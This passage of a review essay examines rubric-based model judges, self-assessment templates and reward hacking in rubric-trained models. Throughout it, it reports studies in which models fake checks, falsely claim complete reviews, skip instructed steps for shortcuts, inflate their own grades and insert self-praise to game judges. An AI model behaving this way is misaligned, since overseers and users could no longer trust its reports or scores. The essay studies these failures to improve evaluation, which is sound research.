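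A judge that gave one score from the original rubric reached 0.46 on the essays, or 0.54 after the same kind of statistical correction. The structure of the form may not explain all of the remaining 0.17 gap with RULERS, because the formula for RULERS also used essay length, which can help predict human marks. The formula for the simple judge used only its scores.

The evidence for anchors is more direct. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had models score answers from 1 to 5, then removed the evaluation criteria, including the description of each score, from the prompt. The correlation with human scores fell from 0.67 to 0.59 for GPT-4o and from 0.64 to 0.56 for Llama 3.1. When they also removed the reference answer, it fell to 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for Llama 3.1.

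Removing only the criteria hardly changed how well five repeated scores agreed, which stayed at 0.91 for GPT-4o, but the scores then measured something further from what people had in mind. Anchors in job interviews similarly improved validity more than agreement between interviewers.

Yamauchi and colleagues also found that describing only scores 1 and 5 worked as well as describing all five, but this may not hold for every task. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten newer models rate how toxic a sentence was and compared their ratings with the average rating from 15 people. On a seven-point scale, the mean error was 0.68 with a minimal prompt and 0.64 when the prompt described only the ends of the scale and gave three examples. It fell to 0.50 when the prompt described every level, set out the steps of the assessment and gave more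 examples.

The same additions reduced the error only from 0.39 to 0.36 when the models rated whether a sentence was positive or negative. People agreed with each other more about sentiment than about toxicity, so anchors may matter most where people can dispute the standard. But the long prompt changed several things at once, so its examples could have helped more than its anchors.

Detailed criteria can also change the kind of error a judge makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked models to mark answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, and gave them the correct answers. The length of the prompt hardly affected accuracy, which averaged 96.5%. But more detail made the models stricter, as it did with the bug fixes. Wrong answers accepted as correct made up 81% of their errors with the minimal prompt and 52% with the detailed one.

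### Yes/no items and graded ones

Several recent benchmarks use yes/no verdicts because these match human verdicts better than graded ones do. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, compares three model judges with human graders. Agreement, measured as the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a similar benchmark, also reports higher agreement with yes/no verdicts for all three of its judges.

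Part of this advantage arises because a judge that guesses between two options will be right more often than one that guesses among three. In *DRBench Pro*, the judge still chose from three verdicts, and the researchers then counted "partly satisfied" as not satisfied. Merging two verdicts can remove disagreements but can't create any. The result is a good reason to report yes/no scores, but it doesn't show that a yes/no form makes the model judge better.

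Hong and colleagues tested a method that turns the criteria into checklist questions. Its results matched human judgments better than a single overall score did in 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, which is little better than chance.

Research on longer scales also hasn't established which is best. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that models agree most with people on a scale from 0 to 5. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, a scale from 0 to 100 gave smaller errors than one from 1 to 7. The human ratings there were averages, such as 4.3, which a judge limited to seven whole numbers can't reproduce. A scale from −3 to 3 made the models overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because they took its midpoint, 0, to mean "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". Longer prompts reduced this error, which supports the claim that anchors give scores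 a shared meaning.

Keeping the criteria fixed may matter more than the number of scoring levels. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open questions in biomedicine, first had judges score each answer on a few broad dimensions. It then switched to a checklist for each question, written once and never changed, and the correlation between judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The checklist allowed partial credit, so the gain did not depend on yes/no scoring.

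That figure measures reliability, not validity, because the benchmark does not yet include a comparison with human experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tests a way of clarifying rubrics without human labels. The clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with each other, but not more with people.

### One full rubric or many separate judgments

If fixed criteria help, having the model judge each one separately seems a natural next step. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric-based evaluation, sends the model a separate request for each criterion, partly to reduce the halo effect. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, separate scores for each trait agreed with human judgments better than one overall score in 11 of 16 cases, though they did much worse on summaries with three of the four models. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites a 2026 analysis of essay scoring and instruction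 following in which separate requests tended to help and more complex rubrics hurt.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, came to a less favourable conclusion. It compared five grading methods on four benchmarks with expert scores: school essays, replies to harmful requests, long answers about biology, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. It used five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, dating from 2024 or 2025.

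- The single-rubric method puts the whole rubric, with a description of each score, into one request, and the model returns one score.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric first, with more explicit rules, a role for the grader and worked examples.
- The list-of-items method has the model check each required element of an answer in a separate request, gives it 0 or 1, and adds up the results.
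- Criteria decomposition has a model break the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, each with its own score. A program then sets their weights to give the smallest error on 85 artificial examples.
- DSPy, a program for improving prompts, tries out different versions of the instructions and keeps those that work best on artificial examples.

Dev and colleagues measured error as the average distance between the model's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. On the essays, which are scored from 1 to 6, an error of 0.12 is about 0.6 points. For each benchmark, the table compares the single-rubric method with the method that split up the criteria.

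| Benchmark | Splitting method | GPT-4.1: single rubric | GPT-4.1: split | GPT-4o mini: single rubric | GPT-4o mini: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Decomposition | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.129 | 0.167 |
| Harmful requests | Decomposition | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Biology answers | List of items | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| DNA orders | List of items | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.131 |

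Dev and colleagues tried decomposition on two benchmarks, and it did worse than the single rubric for all five models on both. The list of items helped the three smaller models on the biology answers but not the two larger ones, although most of these differences could be due to chance. On the DNA orders, the list had a higher error for every model.

Their main result is that a stronger judge using a single full rubric had an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than weaker judges using the same rubric. The weaker judges were a smaller OpenAI model on the DNA orders and Prometheus, an older model trained for grading, on the harmful requests. Dev and colleagues attribute the gap with Prometheus mainly to the weaker model it was built on. No judge in the experiment worked without a rubric, so the result doesn't measure the benefit of having one.

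In RAND's view, more structure does not necessarily make grading more accurate. Larger models can handle several criteria at once, while smaller ones may need them one at a time. Very detailed rubrics can add noise, and methods tuned on artificial examples may fit those examples too closely. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default because it was also the cheapest method. With it, GPT-4.1 came slightly closer to the experts' essay scores than three non-experts did using the same rubric.

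These results are weaker evidence against separate judgments than they seem. Decomposition also replaced the experts' wording with a model's and added weights from artificial data, and either change could have caused the errors. Compliance with a harmful request may also be closer to a single question than to the nine sub-criteria the method used. Rewriting a rubric can do a lot of damage. With metaprompting, four of the five models had almost exactly the same error on the harmful requests, about 0.44, which suggests a fault in the new rubric itself.

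The single rubric still counts as a template here, because it has fixed criteria and defines what every score means. RAND's comparison therefore doesn't weaken the basic case for templates, but it gives developers little reason to make them more elaborate.

### From grading others to grading oneself

The main objection to this evidence is that most of it concerns models grading other authors' work, so it supports self-assessment only by analogy. A model assessing its own answer has the same gaps in knowledge it had when writing it, and it is biased towards its own work. A template can prompt the model to check a date, but it won't contain the correct date unless someone has added it.

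Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment gives some reason to think that detailed criteria won't remove such a bias. A Google model had written the exam answers, and the most lenient of the ten judges was another Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. However detailed the prompt was, at least 96.6% of its mistakes were accepting wrong answers. The other nine judges became stricter with the detailed prompt. A single judge can't establish the cause, and Gemini 3.7 Flash may be lenient no matter who wrote the answers.

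The experiment closest to self-assessment comes from the social sciences. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label about 3,000 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation evaluated software projects. There were six labels, including one for emails that commented on the work of a project's mentors. A researcher checked 60 emails for each label and found that between 8% and 54% were labeled wrongly, depending on the label.

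For the four least accurate labels, the same model then reviewed its own decisions. It received the email, the label's definition, its original reason, and definitions of two errors the researchers had found to be common. It had to write a short analysis before its verdict. The review raised the labels' F1 scores by 0.04 to 0.25, and the two worst labels went from 0.52 to 0.69 and from 0.55 to 0.79.

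This shows that a structured review can improve a model's work, whereas an open request to review made it worse in Huang and colleagues' experiments. But people had already studied the model's mistakes and described them in the prompt, help that an ordinary self-assessment doesn't have. Dunivin and colleagues didn't compare the structured review with an open-ended one, so the gain may come from that help rather than the structure. The model also reviewed only the labels it had applied, so it could remove wrong ones but not add ones it had missed.

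The prompt to GPT-4o also attributed the labels to "another AI". This may have helped, since models in Tsui's experiments corrected an error more often when it appeared in the user's message than in their own reply. Developers could do the same for other self-assessments by sending the work to the model in a new conversation as if someone else had written it.

Dunivin and colleagues first used a stricter form, a decision tree with fixed slots to fill in. They dropped it because it seemed to distract the model from the most important rule, which was to keep a label if at least one reason for it was sound. The simpler version stated that rule twice, but the model still sometimes broke it.

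## The case that models fill in templates without doing the checks

A template requires both the text under each heading and the work that the text reports, but the text takes much less computation to produce. A model can write "I checked this by a second method and got the same result" in a dozen words, while the check itself may take a page of calculation or a run of the program. Nothing in a prompt ensures that a model that writes the sentence has done the check.

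On this view, a template mostly changes how an assessment looks, and a completed one can be as misleading as the surgical records in Copenhagen. If this is right, adding a template will make the required sections appear almost every time but will hardly change the number of real checks, even if models are able to check their work. Testing this requires counting sections and checks separately.

### A seven-step protocol

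Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, made both counts for five sizes of the same model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The protocol told the model to work through seven steps:

1. State the question and the claim.
2. Predict the result before calculating or judging.
3. Work step by step and keep the intermediate results.
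4. Question the data and their sources.
5. Check key results by another method, such as a cross-check calculation.
6. State the assumptions and limits of the conclusion.
7. List the predictions that remain untested.

A control prompt only told the model to complete the task and give a conclusion.

In one of the tasks, an app team sends a questionnaire to its 1,000,000 users and gets 3,214 replies. Daily users make up 89% of respondents but 22% of all users. The average rating is 4.6 out of 5, and the team announces that satisfaction is "extremely high". The model has to say whether the evidence supports that claim.

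The average of 4.6 doesn't represent all users, because the keenest users sent most of the replies. If the daily users gave an average of 4.7, the others must have given about 3.8 to bring the overall average to 4.6. Weighting the two groups by their real shares of all users would then give an average of about 4.0.

Two AI models rated the responses. They recorded a format marker if a response had a section on predictions or limits, and a real check if it carried out something like the calculation above. These are the results for the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, after Yin settled the raters' disagreements.

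| Prompt | Format marker | Real check |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Seven-step protocol | 60 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Protocol with added steps | 60 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Instruction to say if information is missing | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The difference between one check and five could easily be due to chance. The added steps covered what to do when information is missing, and these tasks supplied enough information, so there is no obvious reason why those steps would lead to more checks. Model size didn't help either, since the largest model, using the seven-step protocol, wrote the sections in all 15 of its responses but carried out no checks.

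The model did only one check under the protocol, and it was a poor one. It calculated a margin of error for the 4.6 rating using an assumed spread of answers, and got the arithmetic slightly wrong. Even a correct margin of error would not have addressed the main problem, because it doesn't show whether the right people replied.

Some responses without a check were more useful. Another task described a study of 200 successful startups, which concluded that founders must first gain three years of industry experience. One response pointed out that 3% of the successful founders lacked this experience, and that the study should have included startups that failed. This is a good review, but it didn't count as a real check because the model only reasoned about the figures. Yin's comparison therefore shows that the protocol didn't produce more calculations, but not whether it improved the models'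 judgments.

The experiment is also small. It used three tasks, and all seven real checks Yin found across every model and prompt came from the satisfaction survey, so there may have been little to calculate in the other two. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024. The raters also disagreed at first about the seven-step protocol, with one finding six real checks and the other only one.

Yin also gave the models requests that they couldn't answer properly, such as "My model performs poorly. How do you think I should improve it?" The added steps required them to ask for the missing information and give no advice until it arrived. An automatic reply then said that no more information was available and asked them to continue. The 14-billion-parameter model received this reply in 12 conversations. It had asked for information in all of them, but one rater found that it also gave advice without it every time.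 The 7-billion-parameter model withheld advice in 11 of 15 conversations, and the largest model did so in 5 of 15. Giving advice here may reflect obedience more than shallow compliance with the steps, because the user had just told the model to continue.

### A form that blamed the formatting

In Zhou's experiment, an enforced template made the model assign each failure to one of five error types, and the model gave formatting as the cause in almost all of its first diagnoses. Zhou's explanation is that strict format rules leave a small model too little capacity to find the real mistake.

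Models may have chosen "formatting mismatch" for a simpler reason. Zhou defined it as a correct conclusion in the wrong format, and the form had no entry for "I still think my answer is right", so a model that stood by its answer had no better option.

Sometimes the diagnosis was correct. One question asked over how many centuries a group of dwellings was built. The model answered "Three", which the program marked wrong because the answer key had "three centuries". With free reflection, the model wrote that its answer was correct and repeated it. With the template, it identified the formatting as the problem, wrote an instruction to answer "Three centuries", and passed. Zhou acknowledges that such cases were probably common, because a good model's remaining failures under exact matching are often correct answers worded differently from the key.

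The later attempts are better evidence of shallow compliance. On 58 of the questions, the model repeated the formatting diagnosis on every attempt, whereas a careful reviewer would have started looking for another cause when the correction kept failing.

Another transcript shows how a form can produce a false entry. Asked which of two bands has more members, the model correctly answered "Lawson" on its second attempt, but the program marked this wrong. The form required the model to report an error, so the model wrote that the other band probably had more members and that it had failed to infer this. It then answered "Lawson" again, and the program accepted it.

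Zhou's choice of questions makes the fall in accuracy, from 50% with free reflection to 38% with the template, hard to interpret. The set contained 55 questions that free reflection had solved after a failed first attempt and 45 that it had never solved. Suppose two equally good methods each solve a random 30% of hard questions. If a researcher picks 50 questions that the first method solved and 50 that it did not, the second method will solve about 30 of the 100, and accuracy will seem to fall from 50% to 30%. Zhou's template lost 23 questions that free reflection had solved and gained 11 that it had not, and the way the questions were chosen may explain part of that net loss.

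### What an enforced format repairs

*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) examined how constrained decoding affects a model's decisions. Small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) had to choose one of ten tools for a request, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Lee compared three conditions: free answers with room for an explanation, answers that stopped after one line, and one-line answers that could contain only a tool's name or "None".

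The constraint turned 698 responses that were wrong in the ordinary one-line format into a correct "None". No original response contained that answer in a form that the scoring rules rejected, as some should have if the models had already made the right decision and only expressed it badly. In 545 cases the original had no readable answer, and in the other 153 it had a readable but wrong one. Lee concludes that the constraint makes output readable but does not change the models' judgment.

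The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because we can't tell from an unreadable response which answer the model was likely to give. Something must have guided the repaired answers. For the smallest model in Korean, the constraint raised the share of correct "None" answers by 19.5 percentage points and of correct tool choices by 32.5, so the model wasn't simply answering "None" to everything.

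Lee compared constrained answers with free ones for three models in two languages. In four of these six combinations, the constrained models were clearly worse at recognising that no tool was suitable, by up to 29.5 points, and they were clearly better in none. Correct tool choices rose in all six. In most combinations, the constraint seems to have made the models more likely to name a tool, even though "None" was on the list. A required field for errors or evidence in a self-assessment could similarly lead a model to enter something when it should have left the field blank.

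However, Lee tested tool choice rather than self-assessment, and ran the models as plain text completers instead of as chatbots. The same models produced far fewer unreadable answers in the chat format, so a constraint would have fewer to fix.

### Rules that leave a trace

If models supply what is visible and skip what is not, they should follow instructions better when readers can easily check whether they did. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited a GPT-4o chatbot that had been used in a randomised trial to help young adults think about their careers. They and their AI annotators coded 17,930 conversation turns from two studies that used the same model with different prompts.

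| Instruction | Study | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the scripted ending | Second | 98% of sessions |
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | 72% of replies |
| Ask one question at a time | First | 39% of turns asked for several answers |
| Collect at least 15 responses per session | First | 7% of sessions |
| Do not be overly agreeable | Second | Praise or reassurance in 51.7% of turns |
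| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | A challenge in 1.2% of turns |

The chatbot followed only rules that a reader could grade from the text. But it often broke the rules on the number of questions and responses, which are just as easy to grade. A chatbot therefore seems more likely to follow a rule when a reader can see whether it did, though it may still break it.

The rate of challenges was 1.1% in the first study, whose prompt didn't mention them, so the instruction in the second study made practically no difference. Two human coders often disagreed on what counted as a challenge, but challenges were rare under any interpretation. Praise fell from 84% of turns in the first study to 52% in the second, whose prompt warned against it more firmly, but the participants had also changed, so the prompt's effect on praise is less clear.

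Nepal and colleagues recommend rewriting vague rules so that someone can check whether they were followed, for example by allowing at most one praising phrase per reply. This only partly helps with self-assessment. If a template requires one objection, a developer can easily verify that the report contains one, but a model can satisfy the rule with a trivial objection.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, found a similar split when models received instructions on how to do a task. In all ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to open each file individually and then took a shortcut. The models in the experiments followed the instruction to keep an audit trail 97% of the time, but followed the file-reading instruction 0% of the time and the instruction to mask private data 4% of the time. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance with the file-reading instruction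 rose to 75%, so the models could evidently do the work but skipped it when a shortcut was available.

### Do stronger models do the checks?

Defenders of templates can reply that most of this evidence comes from small or old models. Current models can run programs and open files, so they can carry out checks that Yin's models could only describe.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this reply. The study tested seven recent coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4-Pro. By default, the models ran a recognised checking command after only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which they edited files. The researchers then added an instruction to run the finished work, inspect the output and fix any defects. When this instruction was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the share of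 tasks solved rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.9 on another.

Tests of the finished work decided whether a task was solved, so a better-looking report could not have produced these gains. The changes in score ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 12.6. With the instruction, one model went back to a requirement it had missed and corrected its files. Another deleted part of its finished work to prepare for an extra test, couldn't restore it properly, and failed a task it had passed without the instruction. When the same instruction came in the user's message, scores rose by an average of 1.2 points on one benchmark and fell by an average of 1.1 on the other.

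The instruction asked for actions and did not require a written form. Strong models look worse when they report on finished work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code, and to state how they had scoped the review. The request for the scope works like a template field, and the researchers could compare each entry with a record of what the model had opened.

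In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line was enough for a file to count as read. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed to be complete, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% disclosed it. More than half of every model's incomplete reviews were misleading, and within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more honest about the gaps. Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58.2% of the defects researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for reviews that covered every file.

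Smyth and colleagues designed long tasks to bring out this behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in everyday work. Their results show that strong models often fill in such a field falsely. But the study didn't compare the request for a scope with an open-ended request, so it doesn't show whether the field makes the models' reports better or worse.

A smaller test in the same work shows how a check can fail even when the model has read the material. The researchers asked a model to sign off a mathematical proof with one faulty step. When it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. It also wrote that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification. The faulty step was the only one without a justification. If the form required a quotation, a program that compares quotations with the source word for word,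 as in Hong and colleagues' essay-scoring system, could catch the altered step.

Other false reports are based on a real check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it examines as overstating the success of the task. One database task required the same indexes for three kinds of table. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but the program skipped the indexes under a condition that the tests had not revealed. A template with a line for what each test covered might have exposed the gap if the model had filled it in accurately.

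Admissions of failure are more trustworthy than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build other AI agents, compares final reports with the record of each run. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

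Models can correct false claims when they see the evidence. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model made unsupported final claims in 33 of 512 runs, while a Gemma model made none. The Qwen model corrected all 33 when it received evidence against them, but none when the reply contained no new information. This suggests that a template's evidence field is most useful when its contents come from something other than the model's memory of its own work.

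Listing the right checks is not enough either. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes a Microsoft Phi model that reviewed its plan and correctly listed everything it had to do, then accepted its own unsupported claim that it had finished.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) therefore allows only an ordinary program to record a pass. Models can propose checks and examine the evidence, but their own assurance doesn't count as a pass. If a check fails or cannot run, the entry is "not verified". A model can still propose a check that is too narrow.

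## The case that rewarded templates get gamed

Shallow compliance can occur the first time a model sees a form, but gaming develops through training, which can happen when a developer uses the form's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Typically, the model answers the same prompt several times, a judge scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm uses only the scores, regardless of how the answers earned them.

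Unlike shallow compliance, gaming makes the score keep rising during training while an independent measure of quality stays flat or falls. Experiments on gaming therefore track both.

### A model rewarded by its own grade

In the simplest case, a model writes an answer, grades it from 0 to 1 and receives the grade as its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) proves that the model then always earns more by giving itself full marks than by grading honestly. Wireheading means interfering with how a reward is measured instead of doing the task.

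Suppose honest grades average at most r, which is below 1 because the model makes mistakes. Full marks bring a reward of 1 every time. If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, the totals are

always full marks: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

one honest grade, then the best possible behaviour: at most r + γ / (1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r, however much weight future rewards get. With r = 0.7, each honest grade lowers the model's reward by 0.3. The reward for full marks doesn't depend on the quality of the answer, so it gives the model no incentive to improve the answer.

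The proof shows which strategy is best but not whether a model will learn it in training. Africa and Ting therefore trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. When Llama was rewarded with its own grade for one-sentence news summaries, its average reward rose to about 0.95, while the summaries' real score was about 0.05. When the reward was an external score instead, the real score reached about 0.20. Grades exceeded real scores by about 0.92 on summaries but only 0.20 when the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. A model can also learn a task while learning to inflate its grades, as Mistral did on arithmetic, where it kept an accuracy of 0.75.

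In another condition, the models still graded themselves, but the grade didn't affect their reward. The excess on summaries fell to about 0.55, and it was near zero or negative on the other two tasks. Some of that 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because the real score measured word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words can score low. But both conditions used the same measure and the same prompts, so the drop from 0.92 to 0.55 shows the effect of the reward.

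Ignoring the grade removes the incentive to inflate it but gives the model no incentive to grade accurately. Shao and colleagues instead rewarded their model for mathematical proofs when it assessed itself accurately.

### A model that judges its own answers

A developer might instead have the model judge its answers in a separate step. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged them without a rubric or a reference answer. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou used an answer key, which the model never saw, only to measure accuracy.

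On 1,319 test questions, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A panel of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed at least 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not diverge from accuracy.

Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer in a terse format with little room for reasoning. This was deliberate, since the gap between acceptance and accuracy depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept:

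acceptance rate − accuracy = (share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × share of right answers rejected)

The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When the models could reason at length, they got 76% to 88% of answers right before training, and the gap after training was only about 0.09 to 0.13. This kind of gaming is therefore most dangerous on tasks where the model often fails. It also doesn't happen in every run. With Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose in three of five.

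A small change to the judge's form nearly eliminated the false approvals. When Zhou told the judge to recalculate the result and reject the answer if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when the form required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was shown.

The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that is easy to compare, such as a number. Zhou's judge solved 93% of these problems on its own. On a programming task, writing its own solution first made a smaller judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Zhou also used a version of this check as the reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but training with this reward hardly changed the model's accuracy.

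### The rubric reward

Most open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers use rubrics. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Some versions also subtract points for undesirable content. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that under strict pass/fail scoring, two failed answers both get 0, so the model can't learn from the better one. Partial credit avoids this, but it also rewards incomplete answers.

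Suppose a user describes the signs of a stroke. The vital criterion, with a weight of 5, is that the answer tells them to call an ambulance at once. Six easy criteria have a weight of 1 each, such as naming possible causes and suggesting that the user note when the symptoms began. An answer that meets all six easy criteria but doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance scores 6/11 (0.55). That beats the 5/11 (0.45) for an answer that only says to call an ambulance, so training on these two answers favours the dangerous one.

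The same problem affects gradual improvement. If training raises the chance of meeting an easy criterion from 40% to 100%, the average reward rises by 0.6/11, or 0.055. Raising the chance of meeting the vital criterion from 20% to 30% adds only 0.045 and may be much harder.

### When the judge errs

An answer can earn an undeserved reward because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and weak model, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of three frontier models that weren't used in training checked the results.

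Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the 7-billion-parameter model when trained against the weak judge on medical questions.

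The judges wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally common. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion with several parts, answers that only implied what was required, and answers that made a related point instead of the required one. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak judge made about seven times as many.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of a judge giving credit for something missing from an answer. A patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires a question about where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

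To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and deleted the content that one criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the credits it had previously given for that criterion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. When only generic statements were deleted, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The judges responded to the missing content, but much less than they should have.

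In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the example closest to a gamed self-assessment. They first trained a model to imitate answers written by a larger model that could see the rubric, then used the rubric score as a reward. By step 600, the model had learned to include favourable assessments of itself in its answers. When asked to derive a physics formula, it described the parts of a derivation and added that the answer was "at least 7000 words long" and "meets the rubric criteria", and the judge gave it full marks.

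A search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of this model's answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

A different preparation largely prevented the problem. Another model wrote its own answers from the start, without seeing the rubric. At each word, a larger model that did see the rubric gave its own probabilities for the next word, and training moved the smaller model's probabilities towards them. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of the smaller model's answers, and stricter grading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. Imitating finished answers may have taught the first model to talk about the rubric, although the experiment didn't isolate this cause.

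In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased the reward toward self-praise by adding 0.5 whenever an answer explicitly praised itself. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1.

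On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit the self-praise bonus at around step 478, compared with around step 116 for a bonus for certain words. It may have taken longer to discover the self-praise bonus because, early in training, answers that praised themselves were less likely to do the task well. A developer who checks only the first few hundred steps could miss this kind of gaming. The bonus was also larger and more consistent than most natural biases, so the experiment shows how self-praise can affect training but not how often it does.

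### When the rubric omits something

Better judges don't solve the whole problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong training judge on medical questions, a panel applying the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without the rubric. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

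Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics were one-sided. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for required content and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the rest. Listing what a good answer should mention is far easier than listing every way it could mislead. But the explanation rests on correlations, and the final judges were models, which may miss the same problems.

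*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. It compares how well medical answers cover their rubrics with how well they meet separate criteria that physicians agreed on and training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. A model trained with the weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

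The following figures are for Qwen3-4B, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Reward used in training | Physicians' criteria | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
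| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing the weights or shortening the answers made almost no difference. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, so the sum caused part of it. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for much of the rest.

### Scoring criteria in groups

In a grouped reward, an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the stroke example, suppose the vital criterion and two easy ones form a group with a total weight of 7, and the other four easy criteria form a group with a weight of 4. The answer that omits the ambulance now scores 4/11 instead of 6/11. Adding the ambulance would raise its score to 11/11, a larger gain than any other change could bring.

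With grouping, the short answer that only says to call an ambulance scores 0 because it doesn't complete its group, even though it may be the better answer for the user. In general, the larger the groups, the less the model can learn from partial success. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into a single group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets it compared, so the algorithm couldn't use those sets to favor one answer over another.

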